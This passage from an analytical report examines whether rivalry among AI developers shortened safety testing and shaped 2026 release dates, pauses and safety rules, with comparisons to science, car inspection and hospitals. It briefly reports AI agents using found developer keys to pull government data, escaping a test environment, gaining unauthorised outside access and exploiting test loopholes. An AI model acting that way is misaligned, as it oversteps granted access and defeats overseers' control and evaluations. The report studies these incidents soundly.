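| Thu 3 Sep | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 40 |
| Tue 13 Oct | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 27 |
| Mon 9 Nov | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8 |
| Tue 17 Nov | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | – |

Most of the dates come from the companies' own records: Google's changelog, Anthropic's *Release notes* and announcement of Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Changelog*. Epoch AI gives the launch dates for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5. Axios gives the date for GPT-6 Astra in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and Rojas (2026) gives the date for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

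A model can have more than one possible release date because companies may open access in stages. Developers could not use GPT-5.3 Codex through OpenAI's programming interface until 24 February, 19 days after its launch. Selected partners had access to GPT-5.6 from 26 June, according to Evertune, which keeps a list of AI launches. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* describes a rollout "in phases". The table uses the date a company first offered each model to ordinary customers in any form.

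### What chance would produce

Suppose a developer has three rivals, and each releases a leading model at random, once every 50 days on average. In the week after its own launch, the developer should expect 7 × 3/50 = 0.42 rival releases. The chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.42) = 34%

A rival would follow about a third of the developer's launches within a week, even if the companies ignored each other.

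The releases in the table are a little less frequent, with 16 intervals in 364 days, or one release about every 23 days. The same formula gives a 26% chance that another release follows within a week, so about 4.2 of the 16 intervals should be that short. Four were: Gemini 3 Pro to Opus 4.5, the same-day pair in February, Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5, and Fable 5.1 to GPT-6 Astra.

The table may be missing releases after Gemini 4 Argon, because the dates of Google's other Gemini 4 models are unclear. If the count stops at Argon, four of the 14 intervals are short, compared with 3.6 expected by chance.

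There were four quick follow-ups, and each came from a rival of the company it followed. Given how often each company releases, random timing would produce about three such follow-ups, and four or more roughly a third of the time.

This test is weak, though, because it has only 16 intervals. About eight of them would have to be a week or less for the result to be statistically significant. If rivalry raised the true share of such short intervals from 26% to 40%, researchers would need about 70 releases to have a good chance of detecting the increase, which would take four years at the current pace.

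Counting cheaper models would add more releases, including some strikingly close together. Anthropic and OpenAI both released cheaper models on 22 September, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released something in the first three days of that month. But when companies release more often, more releases will fall close together by chance. If three companies each released a model every 20 days on average, at random times, another release would follow 65% of them within a week.

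### The same-day launch in February

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, which looks like the clearest sign of rivals watching each other. Each company made seven of the releases in the table. If both had picked days at random, the chance of at least one same-day release in a year would be about 13%.

But companies favor certain weekdays. Ten of the 17 releases were on a Thursday, five on a Tuesday and two on a Monday. If each company kept its usual weekdays but chose the weeks at random, the chance of a match would rise to about one in three. A same-day launch is therefore much less surprising than it seems, although these two companies may still have timed it deliberately.

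OpenAI tends to release leading models just after Anthropic does. It launched one within eight days of four of Anthropic's seven releases. Apart from the pair released on the same day, Anthropic never released a leading model less than 35 days after OpenAI did. If the timing were random, OpenAI would have only about a 1% chance of following Anthropic that closely four or more times.

That figure exaggerates the evidence, because it comes from choosing the companies and the eight-day limit after looking at the dates. With a limit of seven days, OpenAI followed three times and the probability is about 5%. Three companies also make six possible pairs of leader and follower, so one pair was fairly likely to look unusual by chance. Next year's releases could be used to check whether the pattern holds.

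Even if two close release dates show that one company rushed, it may not be the company that released second. Anthropic may have heard that OpenAI was about to launch and tried to release first. Release dates alone don't show whether that happened or OpenAI rushed to respond.

### Other reasons for close dates

Conferences bunch releases together and holidays space them out. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, during the week of I/O, its annual developer conference. The longest interval in the table runs from mid-December to early February.

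Shared chip cycles may also bring releases close together. Most developers depend on a few chip designers and one main manufacturer, so several of them can receive a new generation of chips at about the same time. They may then finish training their next models within a few weeks of each other, even if none of them is hurrying. Government decisions can shift dates too. Anthropic had to suspend access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July because of American export controls.

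S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) says Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of announcements, starting with Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro, too soon for Anthropic to have built it in response, so Gemini 3 Pro at most changed its release date.

Some evidence suggests that Opus 4.5 was ready before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Its full version name, as listed by Epoch AI, ends with the date 1 November 2025. If that is roughly when Anthropic finished the model, it was ready 17 days before Gemini 3 Pro's release and 23 days before its own. The dates in the names of Anthropic's other 2025 models fall 0 to 14 days before release, so by this measure Anthropic held Opus 4.5 longer than usual. But the date may not mark the end of training or testing, and Anthropic's newer model names don't include one.

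### When an early launch costs no testing

A company can bring a launch forward without cutting any tests. Suppose a developer will finish testing on 1 March but plans to launch on the 20th. A rival releases on the 5th, and the developer launches the next day, two weeks early but with its testing complete. If its tests had been due to finish on the 15th, launching on the 6th would have cut nine days of testing. An outsider would see the same release dates in both cases.

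A short gap between one company's models doesn't show that it skipped safety work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 12 days after Opus 4.8, but added safeguards that passed some sensitive requests to the older model. Anthropic said that without the safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities to do serious damage.

If a developer does cut its tests, the effect can be large. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model tests that try to find how dangerous an AI system is on a single scale. If the system is d units above a danger threshold and the tests have constant sensitivity r, the chance that they detect this is

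1 − e^(−r × d)

When r × d is 2, the tests catch the problem 86% of the time. Halving the sensitivity lowers that to 63%. It also doubles 1/r, the average amount by which the tests underestimate the danger, so a new capability has to grow further past the threshold before the tests are likely to reveal it.

Bova and colleagues name competition between frontier labs as one cause of weak or late testing, along with uncertainty about how capabilities will develop. Their model is theoretical and does not measure how much any company's testing has suffered. A company that halved its testing time would not necessarily halve the sensitivity of its testing, since it may drop the least useful tests.

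### GPT-4o and Google's conference

The most detailed account of rushed testing concerns an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI unveiled it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's I/O conference. The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) reported that executives wanted to launch before the conference and draw attention away from Google. Safety staff had nine days to run their tests, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check the results.

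The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. It quoted one person as saying the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A member of OpenAI's testing team told the newspaper a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted the schedule was tight. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

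According to the Journal, later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, put the model's persuasion risk just inside the medium category. The company's rules allowed it to release models with medium risk, so a longer test might not have stopped the launch, but it could have given OpenAI time to fix the problem before release.

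These accounts are good evidence of corner-cutting under competitive pressure, because they link a rival's event to a deadline and the deadline to less thorough testing. But they come mostly from anonymous employees, and OpenAI disputes what they imply. The pressure came from competition for public attention, which happens mainly at the application layer. Google's conference would have put the same pressure on OpenAI whatever the HHI for compute was.

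### From months of testing to days

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had cut testing time more generally, recently giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models instead of months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025.

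The newspaper's sources blamed competition. The article named Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as rivals but didn't name a particular product, which places the pressure at the frontier model layer. OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

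Race models would predict this change from the capability gap, since GPT-4 had no close rival when OpenAI was testing it and o3 had several. But a lot else had changed between the two models. OpenAI now releases a leading model about every 52 days, so testing each one for six months would mean having three or four in testing at once. Better tools could also explain part of the reduction. However, Bengio and colleagues found that models now exploit loopholes in the tests more often, which would be a reason to spend longer on testing.

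The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes ran safety tests on an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. Differences between versions came up again in November 2026, when some early reviewers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing its work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days before the launch. A developer that is still changing a model just before launch has less time to repeat safety tests on the final version, though none of this shows that OpenAI skipped any.

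### Safety reports that came late

Safety reports are easier to check than testing, because outsiders can see when a company publishes one. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short document describing a model and its tests, 22 days later. In between, TechCrunch published *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). A Google executive told TechCrunch that the launch was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it was releasing models more often to keep up with the industry. The executive did not blame any particular rival's product.

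OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Epoch AI's index supports this, since GPT-4.1 scores 137.5 and o3, which came out two days later, scores 147.1. The same argument would be harder to make for xAI's Grok 4, which scores the same as o3. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August. Between those dates, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

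The delays show that these companies put launching ahead of informing the public. They don't show that the companies skipped tests, and no source ties Grok 4's missing report to a rival's release. OpenAI published a safety report for o3 on launch day, in the same month that Google's was overdue. The number of frontier developers can't explain that difference, because both companies were in the same market. A simple rule that smaller companies cut more corners can't explain it either, because Google is the largest of the three.

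### OpenAI's code red

The clearest recent example of a company responding to a specific product is OpenAI's reaction to Gemini 3 Pro. In early December 2025, after the model's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in an internal memo. OpenAI paused less important projects and moved staff to speed up development, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*. Goldman (2025) notes that Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after the launch of ChatGPT.

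OpenAI was under pressure because Gemini 3 was beating its models on several benchmarks and ChatGPT was losing traffic. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* mentions concern inside OpenAI about losing consumers to Google. Trout calls this kind of contest an "existential race" for market share, which can distort how companies divide their research spending.

For GPT-5.2, unusually, there is also a report of the planned release date. The Verge reported before the launch that OpenAI had intended to release the model later in December but had moved the date up to the 9th because of competition. The model came out on the 11th. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve it.

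OpenAI disputed the connection. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI also said that selected customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*), which would mean the model existed before Altman's memo.

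That doesn't rule out a response to Google. Gemini 3 Pro came out 23 days before GPT-5.2, so customers who had GPT-5.2 for three weeks before its release would have received it two days after Google's launch. OpenAI may have had a nearly finished model and released it a week or two earlier than planned. This would fit both The Verge's report and Simo's statement that the model had been "in the works for a while".

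It is less clear whether OpenAI cut any safety work. The customers were testing how well the model performed, not whether it was dangerous. The employees who wanted a delay reportedly wanted to improve the model, and there is no report that they worried about unfinished safety tests. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures, and that GPT-5.2 did better than earlier models on "pretty much every dimension of safety". The code red is therefore good evidence that a rival's model can change a company's priorities within weeks, but weak evidence that OpenAI cut safety work.

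Altman may also have overestimated the threat. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Google's model did less damage than Altman had feared and that OpenAI expected to end the code red in January. A company decides how much to hurry before it knows how many users it will lose, so a measure of competition based on actual losses could miss the pressure entirely.

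### Records that could settle the question

The most useful record would be each company's planned release dates, written down before its rivals launched. If a company moved its date earlier after a rival's launch, that would be evidence of a response. If the date didn't change, the two releases probably fell close together by coincidence. Companies would also need to record why they chose the original date. OpenAI may have kept to its schedule for GPT-4o, but it reportedly chose that schedule with Google's conference in mind.

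Researchers would then need to know what happened to the tests. Useful records include the hours staff spent on each test, the computing power used, the planned tests the company dropped, and any problems unresolved at launch. The records should also identify which version of the model each team tested.

With these data, researchers could compare launches by the same company with and without a rival's release nearby. They could also study events outside the industry's control. For 19 days in June 2026, American export controls kept Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, off the market while OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. If OpenAI added tests during those days and dropped them when Fable 5 returned, competition would be a likely reason. But the government's action may also have made OpenAI more careful about its own launch.

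Companies are unlikely to publish all of this, since it would reveal their plans to competitors. They could give it to an independent evaluator in confidence, or release it a year later. Outside testers could start by publishing the date they received each model, the version they tested, and the tests they did not have time to run.

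## Whose behaviour do companies' safety rules and pauses respond to?

Companies rarely reveal how they chose a release date, but many publish their rules for handling dangerous models. A company that fears careless rivals has a reason to write an exception into those rules, and OpenAI has done so. But when companies have held a model back or stopped training, they have mostly been responding to discoveries about their own models.

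### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework is meant for disasters that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

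The exception applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards for that kind of ability, on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, and it must share information to show this.

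OpenAI's shorter public summary mentions only a rival that releases such a model. The full text also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, which would be much harder to confirm from outside.

Any frontier developer can trigger the exception, whatever its market share. Even a company a year behind OpenAI could trigger it with a model that had only just crossed a threshold. The exception therefore depends on how careful the least careful capable developer is, not on the HHI or the capability gap. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the most reckless player sets the standard for everyone.

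The third condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose every company had the same exception and safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a newcomer then released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. The other companies could lower their safeguards to just above 3, but no further.

The exception is easier to justify for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already download a rival's model that helps with cyberattacks, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same help. But a rival's unsafe model does not make OpenAI's own models less likely to escape its control. The first condition should rule out weaker safeguards against loss of control, although OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

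Rivals can also improve OpenAI's rules. OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped it decide which dangers to track.

### Changing the rules

A company can also loosen its rules by rewriting them, even if no rival has been careless. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the ability on which GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded an internal standard. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would cover it.

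Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, that same month, so the change may have had as much to do with the company's own next model as with fear of losing ground to rivals.

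If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework still requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Only the abilities of OpenAI's own model can trigger this rule. OpenAI also decides which safeguards are adequate, so it has a good deal of control over how long a halt lasts.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

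### Holding back Mythos Preview

The first major act of restraint in 2026 came in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) traces the year's wave of caution to the Mythos models, which broke new ground in computer security and could help attackers as well as defenders.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of similar overall capability to Mythos, to ordinary customers about nine weeks after the Mythos launch. Anthropic was probably ahead at first, so it could wait without falling behind. But GPT-5.5 Pro brought OpenAI about level in late April, and Anthropic still waited more than six weeks after that. A company that only took care while it was ahead would have hurried at that point.

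It is hard to say how much Anthropic lost through the delay. It has been short of computing capacity, and a company in that position loses fewer sales by restricting a new model. Anthropic could also still learn from how its partners used Mythos Preview.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI began to hold back after the Hugging Face break-in in July. It stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then gradually restored these abilities under tighter controls. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its Astra model. It slowed Astra's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

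OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account of the work delayed by a pause. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other research jobs were waiting for more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

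OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. It estimated that this used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitored (the compute that runs models rather than updates them). If all of OpenAI's research needed that much monitoring and the company could get no more chips, 83% of its research compute would be left for research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would run at about 91% of its former speed and lose about a month each year. A month is an upper limit, since OpenAI monitors only part of this work, but permanent monitoring could still delay research more than a single two-week pause.

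Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The pause did not stop research generally. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The count doesn't show how large the experiments were, and it could rise if many small tests replaced one huge training run.

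The effect on release dates was also small. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 56 days after its previous leading model, compared with an average interval of 57 days over the past year. Astra might have come out sooner without the pause, but customers would not have noticed an unusual wait.

OpenAI paused again in late September. On Friday the 25th, it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching government websites over the summer. In one case, they had found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, although the data turned out to be public. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also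 said it expected to pause again.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a secure test environment the weekend before, despite the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack. So OpenAI stopped training days after the escape but within hours of telling the public about the other incidents. It may have needed those days to work out what had happened, or it may have been responding partly to the publicity. OpenAI released its next leading model 75 days after Astra, a longer gap than average but two days shorter than its longest that year.

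### Anthropic carries on

In August, the two leading developers responded differently to similar problems. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. But four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

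Both companies were in the same market, and the gap between them explains little, because their best public models had been almost level in July. Their rules may explain more, since OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at the Critical threshold, while Anthropic had, six months earlier, weakened its promise to pause. But OpenAI had also suffered the more serious breach, so it might have paused without the rule.

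OpenAI may also have been worried about losing staff. Its head of safety systems and several others who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. If so, competition for talent made OpenAI more careful.

### Asking everyone to slow down

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Nick Moës, who runs the policy group The Future Society, warned that OpenAI could be "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while its rivals did not. By then, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had signed a letter asking governments and the industry to pace AI development together. Axios describes the companies themselves as having signed the letter, but Siegler also attributes some of these calls to employees,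 whose signatures do not commit their employers.

In September, the companies' leaders made similar requests. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that no lab had solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Yet OpenAI is working towards AI that improves itself, the research most likely to speed the industry up. The same essay says it is doing so partly because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier".

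Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call to slow down on 12 September. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists three proposals. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, which could raise antitrust problems. Democratic governments would then try to bring authoritarian ones into a global effort.

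A company gives up much less by calling for a common limit than by observing one alone. The calls had no visible effect on releases that autumn. In the 66 days after Amodei's essay, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released one leading model, about their usual pace. A slowdown might show up only later, though, because the companies had probably begun training at least some of these models before September.

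Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September rather than contribute to the company's race with OpenAI. Coxon said that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning but thought that Anthropic was trying its best.

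### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* mentions internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making its terms binding.

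It has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, according to Gan. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord's signatories include all five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates of chip use, so a speed limit in the accord would have covered the closest rivals together. Such a limit would have been much closer to the common rule in Gan's model than one company's pause, which achieves far less. The accord asks every signatory to accept similar controls, so none should fall far behind another by following it. But companies can still move faster if they want to, and Chinese developers are not part of the accord.

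### What changed before each pause

The table compares conditions at the time of the three main acts of restraint.

| Restraint in 2026 | Gap between Anthropic and OpenAI | New danger | US government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic probably ahead, then about level | Advance in hacking ability | Mostly favoured speed |
| OpenAI's first pause, July and August | One point | Hugging Face breach, then Astra's hacking ability | Drafting a voluntary review of new models |
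| OpenAI's second pause, September | Tied | Escape from a test environment, incidents on government websites | Opposed slowing down |

The number of serious rivals did not fall before any of these decisions, and may have risen as Moonshot and then Meta moved up the rankings. OpenAI paused when it had almost no lead, the opposite of what a simple race model predicts.

Government pressure is a more plausible cause, but it was inconsistent. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May the administration moved towards testing models before release, a sharp change from its earlier focus on speed. Fortune (2026) reported that by August it was showing companies a draft plan for voluntary reviews that it did not intend to publish. OpenAI therefore had a reason to look careful that month. In late September, however, Trump said that the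 United States would not be "putting on brakes", and OpenAI paused anyway. It still faced some official pressure, because lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down and OpenAI had just been required to warn federal agencies about its own agents.

Only new evidence of danger came before all three decisions. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a leader gains by slowing down once the risk is high enough, even if its rival keeps racing. But three cases are few, and all were chosen because companies held back, which may make danger look more influential than it is. Anthropic's response in August shows that a company can find a serious problem and carry on. Other such cases may never have become public, because a company that carries on has less reason to announce what it found.

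Officials and companies also disagree about which rivals matter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This is a weak argument against a two-week pause, because Moonshot's best model in July was at least five weeks behind the American frontier on either index. Anthropic was the rival that could have overtaken OpenAI in that time. Bessent's argument is stronger against a six-month pause, which is longer than Moonshot's lag on either index.

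### Motives other than safety

Siegler lists some cynical explanations for the companies' caution, such as wanting to keep out new competitors, slow their spending before selling shares to the public, or hide a shortage of computing power. Keeping out competitors could explain why a leading company would ask for mandatory standards, since a small newcomer may find them harder to meet, but it does not explain why OpenAI stopped its own training. A shortage of computing power also seems an unlikely reason for the pause, because OpenAI's new monitoring used more computing power.

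The companies also have strong financial reasons to hurry. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations they could justify only with steadily better models. Some of Anthropic's investors had also wanted Amodei to talk less about disaster, which suggests they did not see the warnings as good advertising. But a company about to sell shares has a lot to lose from another break-in, so OpenAI could have paused for purely financial reasons. Its pauses are still better evidence of restraint than its statements, because they delayed work it wanted to do.

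Microsoft and Amazon have been the most relaxed about the race. Siegler notes that both chief executives have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier, although both companies still have teams trying to build frontier models. Both have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they stand to gain whichever of the two is ahead.

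## What do other industries show about rivalry and safety?

Two AI companies held back three times in 2026, which is too little evidence to show how competition affects companies' caution. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and a few years of history, and nobody has varied the number of rivals while keeping everything else the same. Some other industries come much closer to that experiment. Economists have studied thousands of scientific projects and millions of car inspections, and in some cases a government set the level of competition.

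These studies disagree about whether competition makes people careless. The direction of the effect seems to depend on who suffers from poor work and whether customers can recognise it.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had solved before (*Race to the Bottom*, 2025). Biologists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. These scores measure the quality of a team's work, regardless of the protein's importance.

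Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often other papers would cite its structure. They expected the most promising proteins to attract the most teams. A protein at the 90th percentile of predicted citations was over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than one at the 10th, although most proteins at both levels had only one team. Teams finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, but those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

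Allowing for a protein's size, in case promising proteins are harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. A gap of about 0.5 standard deviations also remained between projects led by the same scientist. A stronger check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they lose less by coming second. These groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, whereas other teams spent less time on them. The quality of the groups' structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply than other teams' did. Hill and Stein conclude from the difference that competition lowered the quality of promising structures by 0.4 standard deviations, and probably more.

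They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project of their own. Those who read that a rival was almost certainly doing the same work expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was unlikely. But the first group scored only 3.4% lower on an index of planned quality checks. The drop was 5% to 10% for the most demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment. If AI developers behave the same way, a large cut in testing time could make the loss of care look larger than it is. However, scientists may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks, so the survey could understate the drop in quality checks.

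Winning these races brings a fairly modest reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that winners got more attention, but the teams they beat were only 2.6% less likely to publish. People can evidently hurry even when coming second is far from ruinous.

Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. On average, the best version of a structure appeared four years after the first. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An update from an AI developer can often correct a flawed chatbot but can't undo a catastrophe.

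### Inspectors who pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state sets. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business, because owners are 11% less likely to return the next year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

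The researchers counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage and controlled for the cars' model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by less than 0.1 percentage points. That amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Rivals made garages only slightly more lenient, but the effect appears where garages had most reason to fear losing customers. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages, were no more likely to pass when there were more rivals. The effect came almost entirely from cars built before 2001, whose test results were easier to fake. Each extra rival affected new garages about four times as much as established ones.

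Chile provides a better experiment, because its government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) compared how the same stations treated the same cars before and after the government let more firms into 13 markets. Pass rates for pollution tests rose from about 90% to 95%, so stations rejected half as many cars. Most of the change came when a monopoly gained its first rival. This would explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competitors within driving distance. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many inspection firms, they found no clear effect.

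The Chilean evidence has weaknesses too. The government mostly added firms where the number of cars was growing, so it didn't choose the markets at random. The estimates are also smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's long-term trend.

Inspections became 26% shorter after a rival arrived. That could mean faster service or less careful work, and AI testing times are hard to interpret for the same reason. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in the affected areas, which is some evidence of harm. But only seven of the markets had usable pollution data, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after two years.

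Stations also became more lenient in safety checks, which cover faults such as bad brakes. This is surprising, since drivers with bad brakes are in danger too and have reason to want an honest inspection. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents, possibly because drivers learned about the faults and repaired them later or drove more carefully.

These garages are more like outside auditors of AI than AI developers. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that finds too many problems may lose business to an easier one. Something similar may have happened with credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. The external audits in the White House accord could have the same weakness, depending on who appoints the auditors.

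### Hospitals that competed on quality

English hospitals show that competition can also make services safer. In 2006, the National Health Service (NHS) began letting patients choose their hospital, gave them information about quality and waiting times, and set prices centrally. As NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains, hospitals earned money only if they attracted patients, and they could no longer compete on price.

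*Death by Market Power*, by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, compared changes after reforms at 162 hospitals in areas with more and less scope for competition. Where there was more scope, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), a separate study of the same reforms, found that deaths from heart attacks fell faster in more competitive areas. Heart attack patients have little time to compare hospitals, so this suggests that hospitals improved care generally, not only for patients who were likely to shop around.

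In an earlier round of competition, in the 1990s, the organisations paying for care negotiated prices with hospitals. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, found that more competition then seemed to go with worse survival after heart attacks. A likely reason is that buyers could compare prices more easily than death rates, so hospitals had more to gain from cutting costs. The later reform changed prices, choice and information together, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

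Fixed prices can't be the whole explanation, because inspection stations in New York and Chile had them too. In all three places, firms couldn't compete on price, so they competed to give customers what they wanted, which was survival for patients and a certificate for drivers.

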